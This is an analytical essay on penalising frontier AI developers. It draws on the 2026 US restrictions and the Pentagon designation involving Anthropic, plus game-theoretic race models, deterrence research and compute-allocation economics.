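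The restriction was preventive. Lutnick did not find that Anthropic had broken a rule, and there was no rule about safeguards. The restriction still resembled a well-designed penalty in one way, because Anthropic could recover what it had lost by fixing a specific weakness, which it did in less than three weeks. Other developers now have some reason to fix reported weaknesses quickly and to show officials their safeguards before a release.

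Developers have much less reason to spend heavily on safeguards if the government may restrict their models anyway. Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on Fable's cyber safeguards in the month before launch. It also says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours working with it to try to break them. The US government still restricted the model, while weaker models that could do the same things stayed on sale.

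If a careless developer faces a probability $p_u$ of losing $L$, and a careful one a probability $p_c$, then the threat makes care worth

$$(p_u - p_c)\,L.$$

If a restriction costs $10 billion, a careless developer with a 30% chance of suffering it faces an expected penalty of $3 billion. If a careful developer's chance is 25%, being careful saves only $500 million on average. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and one order is little evidence of them, but an order that follows no published test does nothing to widen the gap between them.

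Amazon's researchers found a weakness in the model, and a report of it led to the model being taken off the market within days of its release. This may make developers warier of letting outsiders look for such weaknesses or of letting the results be shared. Anthropic, however, set up a programme through which security researchers can submit bypasses of Fable.

Officials soon asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Axios reported that OpenAI said such government reviews were not sustainable, and Axios itself described the arrangement as an ad hoc regulatory regime. The practical lesson for developers was to consult Washington before releasing anything powerful. That could make releases safer if officials test for danger, but it could also benefit a developer that merely has good relations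 with officials.

### The Pentagon's designation

The other case began earlier and concerned how the armed forces may use Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the events, most of which neither side disputes, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

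On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. He also threatened to do the opposite, by declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. A formal notice followed on 4 March. That day a senior Pentagon official was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

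The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic. Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems because an adversary might sabotage or maliciously alter those systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives the government a similar power over purchasing. Neither law is about whether a developer tested its models properly. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

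### One dispute, two rulings

In California, Lin blocked the measures provisionally on 26 March and permanently on 27 August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a prior hearing, and had exceeded its powers under section 3252. Hegseth had no authority under that law to forbid defence contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The government remained free to buy AI from other companies. The Pentagon had justified the measures with a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government abandoned the claim.

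In April, however, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs in wartime, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical system might "fail to engage", MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported. The majority did not require hostile intent. It wrote that the act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the company's petition, which The Vanguard USA quotes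 in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

Both courts could be right on the question of intent, because they were interpreting different laws, but they contradict each other on the government's motive. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Lin held that public criticism was a substantial reason, and that the government had not shown it would have acted without that criticism.

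The chronology partly supports Katsas, since Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract and came two days before Amodei's refusal. But newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, and Michael's memo gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The scope of the response also favours Lin, because a worry that Claude might refuse an order could justify keeping it out of weapons systems and even contractors' military work, but not stopping a parts supplier from using it to write marketing.

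On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force, while Lin's injunction blocks the one under section 3252. Contractors must therefore keep Anthropic's products out of Pentagon work covered by the act, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

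### How much the designation hurt

The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, which is little for a company of Anthropic's size. The threat to its business with other customers was much larger. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the California court that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In October it said the blacklisting had cost it billions in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Anthropic was suing over the losses when it gave both figures, and in its prospectus it warned only that it "may" suffer material losses.

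Hegseth told Anthropic exactly what it had to do, by when, and what would happen otherwise, but Anthropic still refused. In June, by contrast, it complied with the Commerce Department within hours and changed its safeguards by the end of the month. The important difference was probably that giving in to Hegseth would have done Anthropic more than financial harm. A new classifier annoyed some programmers, but Amodei believed that dropping the two limits would betray the reason he and his colleagues founded the company. Many of its customers and staff may also have chosen it for such commitments.

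### What other developers could learn

The designation punished Anthropic for refusing to let a customer use its model for a task that it thought the model could not do safely, which is close to the opposite of cutting corners. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a fair concern, because a general who relies on a system needs to know that it will work. It gives the Pentagon a good reason to choose another company, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

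Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the majority had left contractors to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat. In her view, Congress wrote the 2018 act to stop foreign adversaries from sabotaging government systems, and Anthropic was an American company openly building safety restrictions into its products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court relied on refusals that Anthropic had since resolved, and on the theoretical possibility that it could influence the model through updates. Any developer that trains and updates its own models could do the same.

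Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that no other vendor had raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Rivals can see from the two cases that officials may restrict a powerful model if its safeguards seem too weak, and may also exclude a supplier if its model refuses too much. These demands need not conflict, since a developer could build strict safeguards for the public and looser ones for the armed forces, as Anthropic already did. But a developer that wants defence business now has a reason to train its military models to refuse less, even when a refusal would have prevented an accident.

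## How large and how certain must the loss be?

Neither of the American restrictions on Anthropic rested on a published safety rule, so neither shows how developers respond to one. In the simplest race models, the penalty for breaking such a rule has to be large enough to make the offender lose the race. With a penalty that large, a regulator can make cutting corners not worth the risk even if it catches fewer than half of offenders. With a smaller one, it achieves little even if it catches every offender.

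### A race in which the penalty is lost speed

The race model closest to a compute cut is in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and Francisco Santos, where punishment reduces a developer's speed. Two developers must each complete $W$ steps, and the first to finish wins a prize $B$, which they split if they tie. A safe developer completes one step per round, while an unsafe developer completes $s > 1$ steps and so needs only $W/s$ rounds. If the unsafe developer cuts corners throughout the race, it has a probability $p_r$ of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Both also earn a little from selling products along the way.

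The model scores each developer by its average gain per round. When the race is short and the prize is large, the prize swamps both the product income and the cost of safety work, so the main results ignore them. A developer's score then depends only on its own choice and its rival's. In units of $B/W$, the scores are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | $\tfrac{1}{2}$ | $0$ |
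| Unsafe developer | $(1-p_r)\,s$ | $(1-p_r)\,\tfrac{s}{2}$ |

Ignoring the risk of disaster, an unsafe developer that beats a safe one scores $s$ instead of 1, because it collects the whole prize in fewer rounds.

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if $\tfrac{1}{2}$ exceeds $(1-p_r)\tfrac{s}{2}$, which means

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Whether developers would actually choose safety is a separate matter. The paper imagines a population of developers that meet in races and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Such a population drifts towards the strategy that scores better against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which game theorists call the risk-dominant strategy. Safety therefore spreads if $\tfrac{1}{2}$ exceeds $(1-p_r)(s + \tfrac{s}{2})$, or

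$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

If corner-cutting makes development one and a half times as fast ($s = 1.5$), these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When the disaster risk is above 0.78, the risk alone is enough to make developers act safely. When it is below 0.33, corner-cutting spreads, and in the model developers are better off for it. Between the two thresholds, developers would all be better off if they all acted safely, but corner-cutting takes over. Under the model, regulation is warranted only in this dilemma zone.

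The zone is wide partly because developers fear each other. A developer that knew its rival was safe would find corner-cutting worthwhile only up to a risk of 0.67, but the possibility that the rival is also cutting corners raises that limit to 0.78. With more competitors, it becomes more likely that at least one of them cuts corners and wins. *To regulate or not* puts the upper threshold at 0.94 for five developers, while the lower one stays at 0.33. Starting out safe and then copying the rival's last move does not help, because the rival's head start from the first round is enough to win a short race.

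### When a rival does the punishing

The paper then adds developers that always act safely and punish rivals that don't. If a rival cuts corners in one round, the punisher slows it down from the next round onwards, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. Punishing takes effort, so the punisher slows down as well. In the simplest case, both lose the same amount of speed, $d$.

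The unsafe developer completes $s$ steps in the opening round, before the punishment starts, and $s-d$ steps in every later round. It finishes after

$$r = 1 + \frac{W-s}{s-d} = \frac{W-d}{s-d}$$

rounds. It still wins, because it was faster to begin with and the punisher has lost just as much speed. But it now averages $B/r$ per round instead of $sB/W$. Two punishers racing each other have nobody to punish and average $B/2W$ each. The comparison that decided whether safety spreads becomes

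$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\left(\frac{B}{r} + \frac{sB}{2W}\right),$$

and multiplying both sides by $2W/B$ gives

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s + 2W/r}.$$

For a race of 100 steps and $s = 1.5$, the formula gives these results:

| Speed both lose ($d$) | Offender's speed afterwards | Rounds until it wins ($r$) | Punishers outcompete offenders when $p_r$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 67 | 0.78 |
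| 0.5 | 1.0 | 99.5 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 986 | 0.41 |

If $d$ reaches 1.5, neither developer ever finishes, and the threshold falls to 0.33, which covers the whole dilemma zone.

Cutting the offender's speed by a third barely helps. Most of the improvement comes when the offender has almost stopped, and by then the punisher is worse off than the offender. At $d = 1$ the punisher makes no progress, and at $d = 1.4$ it moves backwards, which in the model means that earlier work is destroyed. No company would punish a rival on those terms for long, so a penalty of this size needs government backing.

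Punishment among rivals is also unstable. Once nobody cuts corners, a punisher does exactly as well as a safe developer that never punishes, so nothing keeps punishers common. As their numbers fall, cutting corners becomes advantageous again, and the population cycles between the strategies. An agency with a legal duty to enforce the rules is less prone to this, although a legislature might cut its budget after a few quiet years.

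### Can a penalty be too effective?

Punishment can go too far when it slows the offender a lot and sets the punisher back only a little. The offender loses the race, which suppresses corner-cutting even when the disaster risk is below 0.33 and unsafe development is the better outcome in the model. The paper calls this over-regulation.

This result depends heavily on scoring developers by gain per round. With $s = 1.5$, a prize won in 67 rounds counts as one and a half times the same prize won in 100. If only the size of the prize mattered, unsafe development could never be collectively better, except by saving the cost of safety work. The warning about over-regulation therefore assumes that finishing sooner is valuable. That may be true for a vaccine, but some AI industry leaders now doubt it for frontier AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei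 argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

Rewards avoid over-regulation in the model. A rewarding developer gives up some of its own speed to make a safe rival faster. If the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses, and the difference is $g$, the rewarding strategy outcompetes corner-cutting when

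$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1+g}{3s}.$$

With $s = 1.5$, a net gain of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.67, and a net gain of 1.5 lowers it to 0.44. A reward achieves nothing if it costs the giver as much as it gives the recipient, whereas punishment works even if it costs the punisher as much as it takes from the target. In the simulations, punishment reduced corner-cutting in the dilemma zone at least as well as rewards did, except when the rewards were large and gave far more than they cost. Rewarders are also rare, because a safe developer does best by accepting rewards and never giving any. A government could avoid that problem by funding the rewards itself, but rewards of cheap compute would speed up the race.

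The paper concludes that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that sanctions are stronger once the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medicines. Regulators can also avoid over-regulation by punishing only broken promises. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises a model in which developers may pledge to work safely and accept sanctions if they don't. In the model, corner-cutting falls sharply in the dilemma zone, and low-risk innovation continues as before.

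California's law has a similar structure, since it fines large developers for departing from safety frameworks they write themselves. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties.

### Who bears the cost of a disaster?

In the basic model, a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. *To regulate or not* also models a version where the safe rival loses some or all of its gains too. This does not change the thresholds in a short race, because a safe developer facing a corner-cutter has already lost the prize and has little left to lose.

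The more serious omission is the public. As an illustration, suppose a disaster costs everyone else $k$ times the prize, and that a race between two unsafe developers ends in one with probability $p_r$. Counting that harm, safe development is collectively better when

$$p_r > \frac{1 - 1/s}{1 + k}.$$

If $k$ is zero and $s = 1.5$, this gives the original 0.33. If the public loses nine times the value of the prize, the threshold falls to 0.033. Developers' own incentives don't change, so corner-cutting still spreads up to a risk of 0.78. The dilemma zone therefore runs from about 3% to 78%, which leaves almost no range of risk where strong penalties would be over-regulation.

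This changes the case for penalties much more than it changes how large they need to be. A developer that ignores harm to the public responds to the same loss whether $k$ is zero or nine. The larger the public harm, the more the government should be willing to spend on enforcement and the more side effects of a harsh penalty it should tolerate.

### A regulator that slows only the offender

Unlike a rival, a regulator can slow the offender without slowing anyone else. The following illustrative calculation builds on the race model and assumes that the regulator reduces every unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to a lower speed $v$ as soon as the race begins.

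As long as $v$ is above 1, the offender still finishes first and most of the temptation to be unsafe remains. The upper threshold, $1 - 1/(3v)$, falls only from 0.78 to 0.67 as $v$ falls from 1.5 towards 1. Once $v$ drops below 1, the safe developer wins, and safety spreads whatever the disaster risk. The penalty therefore has to cut the offender's speed by more than a third.

The compute cut needed to slow the offender by a third depends on how research speed responds to compute. Gan (2026) assumes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that speed grows with the square root of compute, which would require a 56% cut. Under that assumption, a 10% cut would slow the offender by about 5%, to a speed of 1.42, and move the threshold from 0.78 to 0.77. If speed were proportional to compute, a one-third cut would be enough. These cuts refer to compute used for capability research,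 since a developer could protect that research from a cut in total compute by serving fewer customers.

These figures also assume that corner-cutting makes development 50% faster. If development is only 10% faster, a 17% compute cut is enough under the square-root rule. If corner-cutting saves 5% of development time, a 10% cut just about suffices. So a regulator would want to know how much time a particular breach saved. Skipping one dangerous-capability test before a release might save a few weeks, which a modest cut could offset, but abandoning safety work altogether could save far more.

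Delay makes the required penalty grow quickly. In a 100-step race the unsafe developer finishes in round 67. If the regulator acts only after a certain number of rounds, it has to undo the lead that the offender has built up:

| Rounds before the regulator acts | Offender's speed must fall below | Cut in speed | Cut in research compute (square-root rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 33% | 56% |
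| 20 | 0.88 | 42% | 66% |
| 40 | 0.67 | 56% | 80% |
| 60 | 0.25 | 83% | 97% |

After 60 rounds the offender has completed 90 steps and the safe developer 60, and only a near-total shutdown can reverse the result. After 67 rounds no penalty can reverse it. In the original model, punishment begins one round after the offence, much sooner than any regulator is likely to act. By this measure, a fixed 10% cut, announced in advance and imposed a year after the breach, looks weak unless the breach saved very little time.

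### How often must the regulator catch offenders?

In *To regulate or not*, an unsafe developer has some chance of being found out in each round, and if it is, it loses that round's product income. In a short race, even a regulator that caught every offender in every round would barely change developers' behaviour, because the offender would lose its sales but keep its lead. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the prize is worth 100 per round to a lone safe winner, while the two developers share product income of only 4 per round. When those numbers are put into the paper's formulas, the threshold for safety to spread falls only from about 0.78 to 0.76 if detection is certain in every round.

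The same penalty works well in a very long race. If the prize is a million steps away, developers depend on their product income. Without detection, the disaster risk must reach about 0.64 before developers that are always safe outcompete corner-cutters. If others catch corner-cutters half the time, safety spreads at any level of risk. Frontier developers are somewhere between a short race and a very long one. Anthropic has a lot of revenue to lose, but a developer that expects a decisive breakthrough within two years may consider such a loss minor.

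Now suppose that getting caught costs the offender the race itself. Again this is an illustration. Two safe developers would each have an even chance of the prize. A developer that cuts corners against a safe rival wins unless it suffers a disaster or the regulator catches it, which happens with probability $q$. Corner-cutting therefore pays as long as

$$(1-p_r)(1-q) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The regulator has to catch more than half of offenders if there is no disaster risk, more than 37.5% if the risk is 0.2, and more than about 17% if it is 0.4. The two-developer example at the start gave 44% for a risk of 0.2 because the developer there also saved the cost of its safety work.

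Disqualification also removes the fear that drives the original race, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one now wins whenever the regulator catches the rival, instead of losing for certain. At a disaster risk of 0.2, safety becomes the better choice against an unsafe rival once $q$ passes about 35%, assuming that nobody takes the prize if the regulator catches both developers when both are unsafe. Above 37.5%, safety is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does.

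A more certain penalty can be smaller, but only up to a point. Suppose an offender that is caught loses a fraction $\lambda$ of its chance of winning. At a disaster risk of 0.2, deterrence then requires $q\lambda$ to exceed 0.375, where $q$ is the probability of being caught. A penalty that halves the offender's chance of winning must therefore be more than 75% certain, and one that reduces it by 37.5% or less cannot deter even if the regulator catches every offender.

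Deterrence is harder with more competitors, because a developer that follows the rules has a smaller chance of winning. With three developers, the regulator has to catch about 58% of offenders to deter one developer from breaking the rules when the others comply. With five, it has to catch 75%.

These probabilities cover the whole race, so a regulator can reach them with a much lower chance of detection in each round. If a developer cuts corners in each of 67 rounds, a 0.7% chance of catching it per round gives a 37.5% chance of catching it at least once. This calculation assumes that the rounds are independent. A company that has hidden a breach well once will probably keep it hidden, so the real benefit of repeated checks is smaller.

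### What research on crime shows

Research on crime finds that the certainty of being caught deters much more than the severity of the punishment. Nagin reaches this conclusion in *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence. According to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the research agency of the US Justice Department, the certainty of being caught is a "vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Becker's formula, by contrast, gives certainty and size equal weight, at least for an offender who cares only about the average loss.

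Nagin relies on a handful of studies that he finds convincing. Researchers in Florida looked for a sudden fall in offending at 18, when young people start to face adult courts and much harsher sentences, and found almost none. In another study, young men thought their risk of jail for car theft was about five percentage points higher once they reached the age of majority, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less. Long federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicide. California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious offence can bring 25 years or more in prison, reduced arrests among people with two strikes by about 20%, but its cost probably far exceeded the benefit.

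Nagin argues that severity has diminishing returns. Adding years to an already long sentence deters hardly anyone, but adding a little to a very light punishment can matter. In a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". Nagin points out that, to work, the threat had to be unpleasant as well as likely.

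That qualification matters for AI because California's maximum fine is close to zero on Nagin's curve for a company of Anthropic's size. Doubling the chance of such a fine would change little, for the same reason that perfect detection fails in the short race. For a frontier developer, the lesson from criminology is to first make the loss large enough to hurt, then spend money on catching offenders instead of raising the penalty further.

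Nagin also suggests that arrest deters so strongly because it brings the censure of friends and family and a loss of standing, whatever the court decides later. Companies face similar reactions from customers, investors and staff, which can come well before any official penalty. For example, Anthropic's customers raised doubts during its dispute with the Pentagon before any court had reached a final judgment.

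Research on the speed of punishment is less settled. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as most important, its speed next and its severity last. Nagin is more cautious about speed because few researchers have studied it and its effect is unclear even in theory. Someone facing prison, for example, might prefer to get it over with. But a developer in a race would always rather lose compute after winning than before, so delaying a compute cut weakens it.

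### Do companies respond in the same way?

Findings about burglars and teenagers may not apply to the boards of AI companies, which employ lawyers to read the law and can calculate an expected penalty. That could make companies more sensitive to severity than individuals are. The direct evidence is limited. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network, summarises 106 studies of measures such as new laws, inspections, fines and prosecutions. According to Goudie's plain-language summary of the review, regulatory interventions had a small but consistent deterrent effect on offending by individuals.

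The results are weaker for companies themselves. *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016) calculated 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Among measures used on their own, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly deterred companies, and it did not do so consistently. New laws and punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect on them.

The review does not clearly show that certainty deters more than severity. Inspections raise the chance of getting caught, but the "punitive sanctions" category combines the likelihood of prosecution with the size of fines, so its weak result counts against some forms of certainty too. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) also explain in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* that corporate crime ranges from a missing report to price-fixing and fatal accidents, that the United States has no national database of it,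 and that most studies describe individual scandals. They say researchers know relatively little about whether prosecution deters companies better than civil suits or regulation. None of the review's categories singles out penalties that take away a company's permission or capacity, so the evidence is mostly about money and inspections.

The Campbell findings therefore give reason to doubt that raising fines would be enough, and they weakly support inspections. They provide almost no evidence on whether the threat of losing half its compute would deter a company. Schell-Busey and colleagues draw a parallel with responsive regulation, a strategy associated with the criminologist John Braithwaite, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and escalates if a company does not comply. A schedule of growing compute cuts would suit that approach, provided that the regulator could impose the larger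 cuts before the race was over.

### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the race model on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, at speed 1, and unsafe development, at speed 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The winner's prize was 100, while a round of unsafe play paid at most 2.4, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which frontier language models played the same game. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The setback applied only to players who won or tied.

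In the two-strategy model, the difference between 60% and 90% should matter a lot, because the 78% threshold lies between them. But the experiment found no significant difference in how often the two groups chose unsafe development. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The researchers had registered both hypotheses in advance, so this was a fair test, although the stakes were small and the players were not running companies. The result is consistent with Nagin's finding that making an already severe consequence more severe achieves little.

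Participants were more likely to cut corners if their opponent had just done so, and this was the most reliable pattern in the data. A penalty that visibly stops one offender could therefore also make others less likely to cut corners, because they would no longer have that example to follow. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. This finding is less certain because it came from exploratory analysis and was statistically significant in only some versions of it. If it holds for companies, a compute cut that leaves an offender behind but still in the race could tempt it to cut more corners to catch up.

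## Does a developer with fewer resources behave more safely?

A developer with fewer resources does not necessarily behave more safely. If it loses compute, it has to cut some of its work, and safety research is tempting to cut first because it earns no revenue and rarely helps to win a race against competitors. Economic modelling suggests that a moderate loss can make a developer less careful, while a severe one may make it more careful. A regulator can avoid much of the problem by deciding which work the developer has to cut.

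### How developers divide their compute

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, models this choice directly. Developers buy compute at a price $r$ per unit and split it between performance ($X_p$) and safety ($X_s$). Two production functions turn that compute into results:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}.$$

Here $p$ is the performance of the developer's system, and $s$ is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so $s = 4$ means an 80% chance of avoiding one. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly results respond to compute; at 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double the result. $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. At 0, a powerful system is as easy to make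 safe as a weak one. At 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer also does more safety work.

A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and the prize is worth 1. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer also loses an amount $d$. Jensen and colleagues then used a computer to search for sets of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

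### Less compute for everyone

Putting the first production function into the second gives

$$s = \frac{A}{B^{\theta}}\, X_s^{\alpha}\, X_p^{-\theta\beta}.$$

If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by $c$, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of $c^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. Less compute therefore makes it safer only if $\theta\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$, or

$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

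When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, the threshold is $\theta = 1$. The table takes a developer that starts with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster and keeps the same split between safety and performance:

| $\theta$ | Chance with 10% less compute | Chance with half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.1% | 73.9% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 80.8% | 85.0% |

In the full model, developers also change the split when the price of compute changes, but the threshold stays the same. For identical developers, a higher price raises safety if and only if $\theta$ exceeds $\alpha/\beta$.

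Jensen and colleagues do not estimate $\theta$. A more capable system may be harder to test and control, which would make $\theta$ high. But if customers refuse to buy an unsafe product, as they might with a self-driving car, safety and performance go together and $\theta$ could be low or even negative. Researchers also know much less about how compute improves safety than about how it improves performance. A 10% compute cut makes little difference at any value in the table, so uncertainty about $\theta$ matters mainly for large cuts.

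Like a data centre moratorium, a price rise for everyone gives no developer a reason to be more careful than its rivals.

### When one developer loses compute

The same paper covers subsidies that make compute cheaper for a single developer. None of the prices in the paper depends on how a developer behaves, so applying the results to penalties is an inference, and that inference covers only what happens after a penalty is imposed.

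If developers lose something in a disaster, a regulator can make a safe outcome as close to certain as it likes by subsidising one developer's compute heavily enough. Rivals then have almost no chance of winning, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its compute on safety. A small subsidy doesn't have this effect, and it makes a disaster more likely unless $\theta$ is low. The result also depends on developers caring only about winning, because a favoured developer that wants a better system for its own sake will keep pushing performance.

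A severe penalty on one developer reproduces only part of this mechanism. It relieves the pressure on the rival, but the rival still pays full price for safety compute and will stop buying it once another unit costs more than it is worth to them. A regulator could reproduce more of the mechanism by giving the confiscated compute to the rival for safety work.

It also matters whether the developer that loses compute was ahead or behind. Jensen and colleagues looked at a race in which one developer is twice as productive at performance. If $\theta$ is low, helping the leader is worse for safety than helping the laggard, because a wider gap pushes the laggard to cut corners. If $\theta$ is high, helping the leader is better, because a comfortable lead lets it spend more on safety. A penalty changes the gap too, and it also reduces the total compute in the race, so it has two effects that may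 conflict:

| Who loses compute | If safety gets much harder as performance rises | If safety gets hardly any harder |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | Less compute helps, but a closer race hurts | Less compute hurts, but a closer race helps |
| The laggard | Less compute and a wider gap both help | Less compute and a wider gap both hurt |

This assumes that any developer can cause a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, helping the leader is better unless safety gets much easier as performance rises.

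A penalty on a leader that cuts corners could therefore backfire if it only brings the leader level with its rivals, because when $\theta$ is high, all developers have the most reason to neglect safety in a level race. The penalty would have to be large enough to put a careful rival clearly ahead. This agrees with the earlier finding that a penalty deters only if the offender stands to lose the race.

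The model only partly supports penalising a careless developer to help a careful one. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer believes safety is trivially easy, it is better to help the rival who thinks it is hard. When the two disagree only a little, helping the more cautious one often makes things worse, because the less cautious developer responds to falling behind by moving compute from safety to performance, and its rival can't always make up the difference.

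Jensen and colleagues checked these results at many combinations of values but did not prove them. In their model, developers each make a single choice at the same time and cannot leave the race. A real company might respond to a severe penalty by giving up frontier development and selling products built on its existing models, which would remove much of the risk it creates.

### Falling a little behind or a long way behind

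The model can also show how a developer would divide its compute after a penalty. As an illustration, take $\theta = 0$ and $\alpha = \beta$, and let $q$ be the developer's chance of winning. A developer splits its compute best when the last unit is worth the same in both uses, which happens when

$$\frac{X_s}{X_p} = \frac{q + d}{q(1-q)(1+s)}.$$

The numerator is the developer's loss from a disaster, which is its expected prize plus the damage $d$. The term $q(1-q)$ measures how much extra performance improves its chance of winning, an effect that is largest when the race is even. The formula holds whether the regulator raises the developer's price or caps its compute.

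The table gives the ratio of safety to performance compute, relative to an even race, for a given level of safety:

| Damage from a disaster ($d$), as a multiple of the prize | 50% chance of winning | 30% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.04 |

A developer whose chance of winning drops from 50% to 30% has a smaller expected prize to protect, while extra performance is still worth almost as much to it. It therefore shifts compute away from safety unless a disaster would hurt it badly. At a 10% chance, extra performance is worth much less, so a developer that would suffer from a disaster becomes more careful. A start-up that would just go bankrupt has $d$ near zero and becomes less careful the further it falls behind. Even a developer that spends the same share of its compute on safety does less safety work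 if its total compute shrinks.

### What people did when they fell behind

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han provides some evidence about developers that fall behind. They recruited 471 people through the online research platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Against a safe rival, a round of safe development earned 1 and a round of unsafe development earned 2.4. Against an unsafe rival, they earned 0.6 and 2. The risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which a player had chosen unsafe development, so someone in the 60% group who chose it in half the rounds had a 30% risk. A player who had a setback lost all their earnings and the prize.

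Because setbacks never hit the loser, anyone who was sure to lose could cut corners for free, which real companies usually can't.

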